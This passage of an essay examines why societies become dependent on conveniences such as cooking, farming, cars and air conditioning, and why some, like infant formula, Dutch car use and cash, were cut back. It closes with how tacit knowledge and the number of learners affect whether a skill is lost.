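Wu's coffee example describes a self-control problem, and Allcott and colleagues found that such problems were common. Their participants still predicted their own behaviour fairly well. Members of the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4 per cent, and participants correctly predicted that the effects of the payment would outlast it. They were worse at acting on what they knew. A forward-looking person who learns that she will soon be paid to use an app less should start cutting down early, so that the habit is weaker when the payments begin. Participants made only about 12 per cent of the adjustment the model predicts for such a person.

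Even so, people can form habits without making a mistake. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed in 1988 that people could do so while correctly taking the later effects into account, and the model by Allcott and colleagues includes theirs as a special case. A habit can reflect learning, as when someone plays an instrument more because they have become better at it. Mistakes or temptation are needed only to explain why people use a product more than they would have chosen to.

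Standards can also rise without anyone making a mistake. Ramey describes a rational household that divides its time between paid work and housework. When appliances get cheaper, the household shifts time towards paid work if machines easily replace labour at home. If they replace it poorly, the household shifts time towards housework, because the machines have made an hour at home more productive. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gave another reason for longer hours of cleaning. New knowledge about disease convinced housewives that cleaning protected their families, a belief that was not foolish, although advertisers may have exaggerated the danger.

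The other mechanisms can affect people who make no mistakes. In the laundry example, the laundry will close even if every household does its sums correctly. Bursztyn and colleagues state that collective traps can arise among fully rational people who have no problems with self-control. A person can also sensibly let a skill lapse if she is unlikely to need it again, but the skill may disappear if everyone reasons the same way.

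Tierney and Wu may therefore be right about why people adopt convenient things, but a society can come to need those things without anyone overvaluing convenience. This limits what individuals can do. Wu recommends sometimes choosing the inconvenient option, as people do in their hobbies, and that could weaken a habit or keep a skill in practice. But it would have saved a neighbourhood laundry only if many households had done it at once, and a student who quit TikTok while others stayed would give up something that students value at an average of $55 a month.

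## Which conveniences could not be given up once adopted?

Some conveniences have lasted because people changed other things to fit them, such as their buildings, the distance from home to work, the size of the population, or perhaps their own bodies. These are slower to change than a habit, which can fade in weeks, or a closed laundry, which a council can pay to reopen. Four examples, roughly from the deepest dependence to the shallowest, are cooking, farming, American car use and air conditioning. Because all four lasted, they can help explain how a convenience becomes hard to give up, but not how often that happens.

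### Cooking

Cooking greatly reduced the need to chew. In *Catching Fire* (2009), the primatologist Richard Wrangham estimates that chimpanzees chew for about six hours a day and people for about one. He argues that the human body then adapted to cooked food and now needs it.

*The discovery of fire by humans* sets out Wrangham's reasoning. Human ancestors in open country could not live all year on the fruit and greenery that feed apes in tropical forest. In dry seasons they had to eat more meat, roots and tubers, which are much easier to digest cooked than raw. Wrangham dates the change to *Homo erectus*, about 1.7 million years ago, whose teeth were smaller than those of earlier species. Large teeth and a long gut take energy to grow and maintain. Once a group could count on cooked food, individuals with smaller teeth and shorter guts did no worse and had energy to spare. Over many generations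 the large teeth and long guts disappeared, and the descendants could no longer eat as their ancestors had.

People who eat mostly raw food provide a rough test of whether humans could give up cooking. *Consequences of a long-term raw food diet on body weight and menstruation* (Koebnick et al., 1999) surveyed 216 men and 297 women in Germany who had eaten at least 70 per cent of their food raw for an average of 3.7 years. Since starting the diet, the men had lost an average of 9.9 kilograms and the women 12. A quarter of the women and about 15 per cent of the men were underweight. About 30 per cent of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating, and this was more common among those who ate more than 90 per cent of their food raw.

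These people chose their diet, and some may have wanted to lose weight. Many raw-food eaters also avoid meat, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of cooking. But they had advantages no forager had, including shops that sell sweet, cultivated fruit all year. A raw diet gathered from the wild would probably be harder to live on.

Some people do manage on a raw food diet. *Nutritional Intake and Biomarker Status in Strict Raw Food Eaters* describes 16 people who had followed one for an average of 11.6 years, only three of whom were underweight. Semler, in *Raw food diet*, followed up participants in German research from the 1990s and found that most of the 73 long-term dieters were of normal weight. However, many of the original participants had given up the diet, and those it suited worst were presumably the most likely to stop. The group of 16 is weak evidence about fertility because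 it included only five women, who had followed the diet for an average of less than four years.

Researchers also disagree about when cooking began. The oldest evidence of fire dates from about a million years ago and includes burnt bones from South African caves. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that this is too late to explain why brains began to grow, and that the remains are not clearly linked to human activity. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, pounding food with stone tools or letting it ferment could also explain the smaller teeth. Early people may even have wanted fire for something other than cooking, since *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* points to findings that making a fire can take more energy than cooking gives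 back.

This dispute matters less to whether people could stop cooking now. *Man the Fat Hunter*, which rejects the early date, still says that fire use became widespread and habitual around 400,000 years ago. That leaves 16,000 generations, at 25 years each, in which bodies could adapt. *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* identifies genes that cooking seems to have favoured, all of them older than the split between modern humans and Neanderthals, at least 275,000 years ago.

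Cooking therefore belongs on the fourth step of the reversibility scale. A person with access to a good supermarket can stop cooking, at some risk of becoming underweight and less fertile. No one knows whether a whole population could stop and still raise enough children, and no population is likely to try.

### Farming

Many writers believe that the first farmers were worse off for giving up hunting and gathering. In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls this change a luxury trap. Foragers in the Middle East began to camp longer near wild wheat because it was easy food. They scattered some grain, then learned to sow it and clear ground for it, and each step promised a little more food for a little more work. Women who stayed in one place could have babies closer together, so the extra grain fed extra children instead of making life easier. By the time the work had become much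 heavier, nobody remembered living differently, and there were too many people to go back to foraging.

The geographer Jared Diamond had made a similar case in a 1987 essay, calling farming the worst mistake in human history. He cited skeletons from Greece and Turkey, where men's average height fell from 5 feet 9 inches near the end of the last ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At a burial site in Illinois, people who had taken up intensive maize farming had about 50 per cent more enamel defects than the foragers before them, a sign of poor nutrition in childhood.

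Later work has mostly supported the fall in height. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which reviews this research, notes that in some places height did not change or rose slightly for a time. It attributes the usual decline to famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

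*The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that Europe's hunter-gatherers were genetically taller than its first farmers, so the farmers would have been shorter even on the same food. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues accounted for this by comparing the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than the people who came before farming. The result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, but it makes a purely genetic explanation unlikely.

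Early farmers' shorter stature does not necessarily mean that farming was a mistake. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies but higher fertility, and that their population grew. It suggests that their bodies put energy into reproduction instead of growth. A family that wanted many children might have accepted this trade-off if they had known about it.

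People also seem to have become dependent on farming more slowly than Harari's trap implies. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow point out that cereals in the Middle East took about 3,000 years to become fully domesticated, although experiments suggest that a few centuries would have been enough. They conclude that people grew some crops for a very long time without committing to farming. The slow change in the plants suggests that many generations could still have stopped growing them, though it does not prove that anyone deliberately kept that option open.

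Some early farmers in Britain apparently stopped growing cereals. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) used several hundred radiocarbon dates taken directly from crop remains and wild plant foods. They concluded that cereals arrived in about 4000 BC, that Britons lived largely from livestock between 3300 and 1500 BC, and that crop-growing returned on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop tested this account against plant remains from Scotland. She questions whether it holds for the whole of the British Isles and offers other explanations for the shortage of grain. Even if Stevens and Fuller are right, the Britons kept their animals, so they gave up one kind of farming without returning to foraging.

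The population fell in the same period, which Stevens and Fuller link to the climate. A smaller population can give up a crop that feeds many people from little land, but a growing one cannot, even if the growth is too slow for anyone to notice. If a village of 100 grows by 0.1 per cent a year, it gains two or three people in a generation and doubles in about 700 years. Everyone can act sensibly throughout, yet by then a return to gathering on the same land would leave half the village without food. Its neighbours will also have cleared much of the forest where the villagers' ancestors hunted.

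Harari estimates that between five and eight million foragers lived on Earth before farming. There are now more than eight billion people, so the wild food that supported everyone then would feed about one person in a thousand today, even if all the wild land remained. A band of early cultivators could abandon their plots after a bad year, which put them on the first or second step of the reversibility scale. Humanity as a whole can no longer go back to foraging, so it is now on the fourth step.

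### Cars in the United States

In 1900, most people in American cities travelled on foot or by electric tram, and children played in the street. When cars began to kill large numbers of pedestrians, many residents blamed the drivers. In 1923, some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device to limit every car to 25 miles an hour, according to the historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. Motoring groups then promoted rules requiring pedestrians to cross only at certain places, and popularised the word "jaywalker" for those who disobeyed. Los Angeles adopted such rules in 1925, and other cities copied them.

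Zoning then put homes further from shops and workplaces. From the 1910s, American cities adopted codes that kept them out of residential districts, and many suburbs later set a minimum plot size. After the Second World War, cities commonly required parking spaces with every new building, which pushed buildings further apart. In 1956, the federal government agreed to pay 90 per cent of the cost of a national motorway network.

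Distance affects shops as well as walkers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grocery needs 1,500 households and that customers will walk half a mile to it. The area within half a mile of the shop is about 500 acres. At eight homes an acre, it holds 4,000 households and the shop does well. At two homes an acre, it holds only 1,000, so the shop closes or moves to a main road with a car park. Tram stops have the same problem, because most of their passengers have to live within walking distance.

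A popular story blames General Motors for the loss of the trams. From the late 1930s, National City Lines, which had money from oil companies, a tyre maker and General Motors, bought transit systems in dozens of cities and replaced many of their trams with buses. In 1949, a jury convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to those systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to take control of the transit business.

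The trams had been in trouble long before that. Many operators had agreements with cities that fixed the fare at five cents, while prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920. Operators often also had to maintain the paving around their rails, which motorists used for free. Cars on the tracks slowed the trams, so more passengers bought cars, which slowed the trams further. Paris had closed its tram network by the end of the 1930s and London closed its own in 1952, though National City Lines owned neither. The company probably made trams disappear sooner in some American cities, but most would have disappeared anyway.

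In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2023, about 69 per cent of workers drove to work alone and 9 per cent shared a car. Between 3 and 4 per cent used public transport, and fewer than 3 per cent walked. The share driving alone had fallen from about 76 per cent in 2019, while the share working from home had risen from about 6 to 14 per cent. Workers had not returned to older ways of travelling, and the share using public transport had also fallen.

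Some Americans can give up their cars by moving to a dense neighbourhood, if they can afford one. The country as a whole is on the third step of the scale, and rebuilding it would be slow. American builders finish roughly 1.5 million homes a year, and the country has more than 140 million. Even if every new home replaced an old one and stood within walking distance of shops, replacing half of them would take nearly half a century. Street rules and zoning codes are easier to change, and Dutch cities have taken back a good deal of street space from cars. But a new zoning code mostly affects what people build next.

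### Air conditioning

Air conditioning replaced designs that had kept buildings fairly cool without it. Arsenault's *Cooling the South* lists features once found in houses in the American South, including high ceilings, broad eaves, open porches, floors raised off the ground and trees on the sunny side. Cinemas began installing cooling in 1924, but few homes had it until a cheap window unit arrived in 1951. Builders then began putting up similar houses from Maine to California, with low ceilings and small windows. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *AC* (2010), says this was partly because developers who could rely on air conditioning saved money by leaving out cross-ventilation and bulldozing shade trees.

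People also moved to hotter places. Seven million people moved to the South between 1970 and 1978, twice as many as moved away, and Arsenault attributes much of this migration to air conditioning. Standards of comfort rose as air conditioning spread. By 1980, a governor of South Carolina was arguing that cooling a Southern home was as essential as heating a Northern one.

Residential air conditioning has also saved many lives. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, combined monthly deaths in each state with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004. They compared, for example, an unusually hot July in Illinois with other Julys there, after adjusting for anything that affected the whole country that month. Days with an average temperature above 80°F (27°C) became about 75 per cent less deadly over the century, with nearly all the improvement after 1960. If such days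 were still as dangerous as before, about 20,000 more Americans would die each year.

The share of homes with air conditioning rose from 12 per cent in 1960 to 55 per cent in 1980, and this accounts for essentially the whole decline in heat deaths. Access to electricity and the number of doctors had no detectable effect on them. States did not adopt air conditioning at random, so something else that spread at the same time could be responsible. Barreca and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on cooler days, and it protected people over 65 more than others. It also reduced deaths from heart and lung disease, which heat makes worse, but not deaths from road accidents.

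A survey by the US Energy Information Administration found that 88 per cent of American households used air conditioning in 2020. In Phoenix, Arizona, 99 per cent of homes have central air conditioning, and a power cut there could be disastrous. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) simulated five-day heat waves in Phoenix, Atlanta and Detroit with and without electricity. They modelled temperatures in different kinds of home to estimate each resident's exposure to heat. Losing power more than doubled the estimated rate of heat deaths across the three cities. In Phoenix, more than half the population would need medical attention, and Fronteras Desk's *Blackout during Phoenix heat wave could kill thousands* reports that almost 13,000 people could die there.

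Phoenix therefore meets the definition of dependence. Without air conditioning, far fewer people would live there, and their houses would have been better suited to the heat. But even if a disaster as deadly as the simulated one struck some American city every year, it would kill fewer people than the 20,000 whom air conditioning saves. This comparison is crude, because the two numbers come from different models and the people at risk in Phoenix are mostly not the people saved elsewhere. It is still enough to show that a society can depend deeply on a technology and be right to keep it.

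Air conditioning is also spreading in the rest of the world. *Cooling a hotter world* (2026), a commentary by the International Energy Agency, estimates that about 40 per cent of people have access to it. The agency expects annual electricity demand for cooling, now about 2,900 terawatt-hours, to grow by 1,600 terawatt-hours by 2035 under present policies. In a separate commentary, it expects ownership in Indonesia to rise from 14 per cent of the population in 2023 to 85 per cent by 2050. Hot weather also has a lasting effect on demand, because people who buy their first unit during a heat wave keep it afterwards.

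These countries could get most of the benefit while depending less on air conditioning. In moderate climates, shading, ventilation and fans can often replace it, according to the IEA. In hotter climates, they reduce the need for it. An air conditioner set to 26°C with a fan feels as comfortable as one set to 24°C without a fan, and uses about a quarter less energy. Stone and colleagues recommend more trees and reflective roofs, which also work during a power cut. The reduction in deaths that Barreca and colleagues measured is a reason to want cool homes, but achieving it does not require houses that become dangerous when the power fails.

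How easily people can give up air conditioning depends on where they live. A household in a mild climate can switch it off and open a window, which puts it on the first step of the scale. A house in Phoenix with a low ceiling and no shade would need rebuilding to do without it, and a city of such houses is on the third step. Governments can still reduce the use of air conditioning without ending it. Since March 2026, amid an energy crisis, eight countries have introduced limits on cooling, and six of them set minimum temperatures for offices. The Seychelles asked public offices to switch off their air conditioning once a week.

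## Which conveniences were given up or cut back, and why?

American families came to rely on infant formula, and then many of them cut back. In 1971, fewer than one in four American mothers breastfed a newborn at least once. In 2017, mothers breastfed 84 per cent of babies at least once, according to *Bifidobacterium Species Colonization in Infancy*. Dutch cities have also given street space back to cyclists, Sweden and Norway have passed laws to protect cash, and schools in many countries have banned phones. Two much older cases, guns in Japan and wheels in the Middle East, are harder to interpret.

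### Infant formula

Breastfeeding began to decline in the late 1800s. As families moved to cities, many European and American women started giving babies cow's milk soon after birth, according to *Contaminants in Human Milk*. Manufacturers had been selling formula since the 1860s, and doctors later recommended it as the scientific way to feed a child. *Mother's Milk and the Environment* reports that by 1971, only 5 per cent of American mothers were still breastfeeding at six months.

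By then La Leche League was already supporting the recovery. Seven mothers in a suburb of Chicago had founded it in 1956 so that women who had breastfed could teach women who had never seen it done. *Breastfeeding* describes how the League later trained health professionals and campaigned for feeding breaks and rooms at work. It had little help from the federal government at first. In 1981, the United States cast the only vote against an international code restricting the marketing of formula.

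Breastfeeding recovered anyway, though not steadily. Between 50 and 60 per cent of mothers started breastfeeding in the 1980s, and the figure was still only 60 per cent in 1995. Rates later rose as hospitals changed their routines, and a 2010 law gave many employees breaks to pump milk. Some mothers returned to breastfeeding with the help of another convenience technology, the electric breast pump.

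*Mother's Milk and the Environment* credits the recovery largely to parent education and better support for mothers. American trends alone can't prove this, because feminism and the natural childbirth movement were changing attitudes in the same years. A trial in Belarus provides stronger evidence that support increases breastfeeding. Michael Kramer and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 31 maternity hospitals and their clinics either to train staff in supporting breastfeeding or to carry on as before. At three months, 43 per cent of mothers in the first group were feeding their babies only breast milk, compared with 6 per cent in the second.

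Formula remains common in the United States. *California provider and advocate perspectives about opportunities to optimize nutrition services* reports that at six months, 56 per cent of babies get some breast milk and 25 per cent get only breast milk, and attributes these rates partly to the lack of paid leave. Families who use formula can't always switch back to breastfeeding. Milk production depends on frequent feeding or pumping, so a mother who stopped weeks ago can't easily start again. When one of the country's largest formula factories closed in February 2022, many parents had no good alternative. But parents decide again with each birth, and the next mother can choose to breastfeed without anyone having to rebuild anything first.

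### Dutch streets

After the Second World War, Dutch planners began adapting cities to cars, much as American planners had. *Making Cycling Irresistible* (2008), by the transport researchers John Pucher and Ralph Buehler, reports that bicycles accounted for 50 to 85 per cent of trips in a sample of Dutch, Danish and German cities in 1950, but only 14 to 35 per cent in 1975. Traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1971, including more than 400 children.

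In 1972, the Dutch journalist Vic Langenhoff, who had lost a daughter in a road accident, published an article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the child murder"). Parents took the phrase as the name of a campaign for safer streets. In October 1973, Arab oil producers announced an embargo against the Netherlands, and the government banned Sunday driving from November until early January. Cyclists formed their own union in 1975.

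West Germany and Switzerland also had car-free Sundays that autumn, but neither turned to cycling on the Dutch scale, so the oil crisis can't explain the change by itself. It probably helped campaigners who were already active, because people could see what a street without cars was like.

The national government then paid for trial cycle routes in Tilburg and The Hague. In 1976, it gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where pedestrians have priority. The effect on cycling was often modest. When Delft improved its whole cycle network in the 1980s, the bicycle's share of trips rose from about 40 to 43 per cent. In Pucher and Buehler's sample of cities, the bicycle's share had recovered to between 20 and 43 per cent by 1995, still far below its 1950 level.

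The Dutch gave up some of the space and speed that drivers had in towns, but they kept their cars. They now make a little over a quarter of their trips by bicycle, and they own about nine million cars, up from about two and a half million in 1970.

### Cash in Sweden and Norway

The share of Swedes who had paid cash for their last purchase in a shop fell from about 40 per cent in 2010 to 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in September 2025, according to the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Seven in ten households said they could manage without cash, but almost half of respondents disliked its decline, up from 36 per cent in 2022. The Riksbank suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have made people more aware of crises.

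A campaign called Kontantupproret ("the cash uprising") had defended cash for years. Its members include groups representing pensioners, disabled people and small business owners, according to Cash Matters, which also campaigns for cash. The government was also concerned about people without digital payment, and feared that a cyberattack or power cut could stop people buying food and medicine, as Dagens PS's *Ny lag om kontanter 2026* explains.

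Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash for payments of up to about 5,900 kronor. However, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026) lets a shop refuse cash if handling it would make the premises unsafe or too expensive to keep open, and refuse any single payment for an acceptable reason. The law contains no penalty, although a motion by Green members of parliament had asked the government to plan for supervision and sanctions. The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported on a food shop that was refusing cash despite the coming law.

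It is too early to tell whether Swedes will use more cash as a result, because the latest survey predates the law. Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay in cash earlier, on 1 October 2024, according to Life in Norway's *Norway Strengthens Right to Pay in Cash*. Cash made up 8 to 9 per cent of payments there in 2019 and about 3 per cent from 2020 to spring 2026, according to *Retail Payment Services 2025* from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. The share stopped falling four years before the law changed and has not risen since.

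That would not matter much if people wanted cash only as a fallback. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which 42 per cent of Norwegians said they had put cash aside for emergencies, and one in four used cash at least monthly. The Riksbank recommends keeping about 1,000 kronor at home for each adult.

But a fallback such as cash also needs machines, vans and staff, which cost nearly as much when few people use it. Norway had 1,950 cash machines in 2015 and 1,028 in 2025. The average fee for paying a bill in cash at a bank counter rose from 117 kroner at the start of 2024 to 144 kroner at the start of 2026, while an online payment cost less than one krone. The neighbourhood laundries lost their customers in much the same way.

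A country can also have a fallback that fails when people need it. Nearly 1,500 Norwegian shops let customers withdraw cash with a domestic bank card, but not when the card system breaks down and switches to its backup. In Sweden, up to 30 per cent of the main network's cash machines were out of service at times between May and September 2025. The banks still met their legal target for access to cash, partly because the count includes supermarkets where only customers of two banks can withdraw cash, as the Riksbank points out.

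Both countries have begun to strengthen this system. The Riksbank has opened new cash depots in Malmö and Sundsvall, and the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* says that Swedish banks must now offer consumers enough places to deposit cash. Neither country has tried to get people to use card or phone payments less often.

### Phones and screens in schools

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counted 79 education systems with a national ban on phones in schools at the end of 2024, up from 60 a year earlier. A ban can remove the kind of collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured among students, because a pupil misses much less when the other pupils don't have their phones either.

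Studies of school phone bans disagree, and those that find benefits mostly find small ones. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared test scores before and after bans at 91 English schools. Scores rose by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary), and by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation among the weakest pupils. Researchers repeated the analysis in Sweden and found no effect.

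Schools that ban phones may differ from other schools in ways that comparisons between them miss. Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges had to hand in their phones before class. Handing in phones raised grades by about 9 per cent of a standard deviation, and weaker students gained most. The students were older than most pupils affected by school bans, but this is the best evidence that removing phones from classrooms helps people learn.

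Effects on mental health are less certain. Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found that Norwegian girls sought less specialist psychological care after their schools restricted phones. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools and found no difference in wellbeing between pupils at schools with strict phone rules and those at schools with relaxed ones. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during school hours, but not measurably less overall.

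Swedish schools adopted laptops and tablets early, but the government has since moved back toward printed books. In 2023, it set aside 685 million kronor for textbooks, and it later dropped a requirement for preschools to use digital tools. Ministers pointed to a fall in ten-year-olds' reading scores between 2016 and 2021, though the pandemic, which began during that period, may have contributed to the fall.

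Pablo Delgado and colleagues (2018) provide better support for the policy. They combined 54 studies and found that people understood a text somewhat better on paper than on a screen, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These studies mostly tested people on a single text, though, so a child who learns from books for years might benefit more or less than that.

### Guns in Japan and wheels in the Middle East

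Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan abandoned a superior weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. After the Tokugawa family took power in the early 1600s, the new government put gunmakers under central control and ordered fewer guns. Samurai went back to the sword, which Perrin thinks they preferred partly for its beauty and status. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan quickly rearmed.

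Critics reply that Japan never gave up guns. The historian David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes farmers who kept many guns to protect crops from boar and deer. Domains also kept military guns in their armouries. The long peace explains much of the decline, since a government with no wars to fight needs few weapons. The case shows that a state can restrict a useful technology while its rivals are weak or far away, but it is poor evidence that a whole society chose to give one up.

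Richard Bulliet's *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) describes how carts largely disappeared from the Middle East between about the third and seventh centuries AD, after thousands of years of use. Bulliet argues that camels had become the cheaper way to carry goods, thanks to a better saddle and the growing power of the peoples who bred them. He cites a Roman price list from AD 301, which allowed 20 denarii a mile for a wagon carrying 1,200 pounds and 8 for a camel carrying 600. Two camels could therefore carry the wagon's load for 16 denarii a mile, a fifth less.

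Part of his evidence that carts vanished is their scarcity in texts and pictures, which is always risky to rely on, and carts did survive in places such as Anatolia. But if he is broadly right, traders gave up the wheel because camels were more convenient. Roads then decayed, and streets became too narrow for carts because camels did not need wider ones. Wheels returned in large numbers only in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when governments cut wide new streets through old cities.

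### What the reversed cases have in common

Four things might explain why people gave up or cut back some conveniences and not others: a minority had kept the old practice alive, the infrastructure for it had survived, an organised group stood to gain from the reversal, or even a partial reversal was useful. The table compares the six cases in this section with the four lasting ones, roughly in order of their step on the reversibility scale.

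| Case | Step | How far people went back | Old practice alive? | Infrastructure survived? | Organised group? | Partial retreat useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant formula, US | 1 | Most mothers start breastfeeding; many use formula later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air conditioning | 1 to 3, by place | Some limits on use | Yes | In mild climates | Few | Yes |
| Phones and screens in schools | 2 | Less use in school, little change outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
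| Cashless payment, Sweden and Norway | 2 | Legal protection for cash, no recovery in its use | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Guns, Japan | 2 | Fewer military guns | Yes | Yes | Yes, the state | Only in peacetime |
| Cars, Dutch cities | 2 to 3 | More cycling, but also more cars | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Cars, US | 3 | Hardly at all | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but it lost | Little in suburbs |
| Camels replacing wheels | 3 | Wheels returned after a thousand years | Mostly elsewhere | No | Yes, states | Unclear |
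| Farming | 4 | Not at all, for humanity as a whole | In a few societies | No | No | Very little |
| Cooking | 4 | Not at all, for humanity as a whole | Among a few people | No, bodies changed | No | Very little |

People seem more likely to return to an older practice when a minority never gave it up. La Leche League could teach breastfeeding because some women still did it, and the Dutch had never stopped cycling. But a few societies still forage and some Americans still walk to work, and most other people haven't gone back to either practice. Knowing how to forage doesn't help much when wild food can no longer feed the population.

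Organised groups were active in every modern reversal, but in at least one case dependence lasted despite them. Cincinnati's campaigners for slower cars lost their vote. The Dutch campaigners also faced a car lobby, but most Dutch cities were still compact enough for people to manage without driving. Organised campaigning may therefore determine whether a society gives up a convenience, but only where buildings and distances still allow people to live without it.

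Infrastructure better distinguishes the conveniences people gave up from those they kept. Where mothers, classrooms and compact towns could still support the old practice, people returned to it within a few decades. Where that support had gone, as in American suburbs, they mostly kept the convenience. The return of the wheel is an exception, though it took a very long time and a great deal of demolition. Air conditioning in mild climates is the opposite exception, because many households could easily open a window instead but keep the machine because they like it.

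Another explanation fits about equally well, which is that people cut back on conveniences when even a partial retreat was useful. One more breastfed baby, quiet classroom or safe street is a benefit even if nothing changes elsewhere, so campaigners could win something early and build on it. By contrast, a family that sells its car in a dispersed suburb gets mostly inconvenience. By this standard, air conditioning is a good candidate for cutting back, since shade and fans save electricity even in a house that keeps its air conditioner.

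Ten cases are too few to settle which explanation is right, especially when their outcomes are already known. Surprising reversals are better documented than failed attempts, so the table may make organised campaigns look more effective than they are. The reversibility scale is also partly circular, because a dependence belongs on the fourth step only if nobody will go back or nobody can. A fairer test would list the conveniences that had spread widely by, say, 1950, score each on the four explanations using only what people knew then, and count how many people later cut back.

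Such a test would also have to measure cutting back separately from giving up. In all the modern cases, people only cut back, and they could still use the newer technology when the old practice was too much trouble. Parents could still buy formula for the night feed, and Dutch families could still drive to the coast. Having that option probably made cutting back easier to accept, so these cases are weak evidence that a society could manage if the technology disappeared.

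## Can a whole society forget how to do without a technology?

A society that stops practising a skill altogether has to rely on what its last practitioners wrote down, and they may have left out much of what they knew. If every American mother had given up breastfeeding, La Leche League would have had to teach it from books alone.

### What instructions leave out

A baker can read in a recipe that she should knead dough until it is elastic, but she learns what that feels like by kneading, preferably beside someone who can tell her to keep going. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call this tacit knowledge. Nobody has put it into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents are a poor way to store it or pass it on.

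MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They wrote in *The Independent* that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner thought the design work at Los Alamos was so simple that he advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

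MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent much of the design instead of copying it, though they would still have the published physics and would know that such weapons work. Some people would welcome this loss. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament harder to reverse.

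The United States later had trouble remaking just one ingredient of a warhead. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more Fogbank, it had few records of how the material was made in the 1980s. Almost everyone who had made it had retired or left, and the only remaining production facility was a small pilot plant.

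The NNSA recognised the danger in 2000. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the pilot plant lost its funding for a time, and the agency put off developing the substitute until 2007, when it could not produce usable Fogbank. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million for fixing production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant on standby. After refurbishing an earlier warhead, the agency had warned against assuming that it could make something again just because it had made it before.

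Los Alamos later reported that modern purification had caused the problem by removing an essential impurity from one of the raw materials. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so better notes from them might not have solved the problem.

Lost knowledge was only part of the trouble, however. GAO blamed management for much of the delay, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued that GAO had found a badly managed programme and not a lack of expertise. The NNSA did eventually make Fogbank again, and told the Center that the new material was at least as good as the original. But Fogbank may not be an unusual case. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* describes a later finding that the agency had documented the recipes for other weapons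 materials poorly or seldom practised making them.

### How many learners does a skill need?

Even a skill in daily use can decay if too few people learn it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, models how this could happen. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before, such as the best maker of fishing nets. A typical learner falls short of her skill by an amount a, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Learners also vary, by an amount b, because they make different mistakes and lucky guesses, so a few become more skilled than the person they copied.

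The change in average skill from one generation to the next depends on two quantities:

- The best net-maker is above the average of her own generation by b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This lead grows with N for the same reason that the tallest of 1,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of ten.
- The average of her pupils is below her by a − 0.577b. The 0.577b appears because a few very good pupils pull the average above the typical result.

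Subtracting the pupils' shortfall from her lead gives the formula:

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

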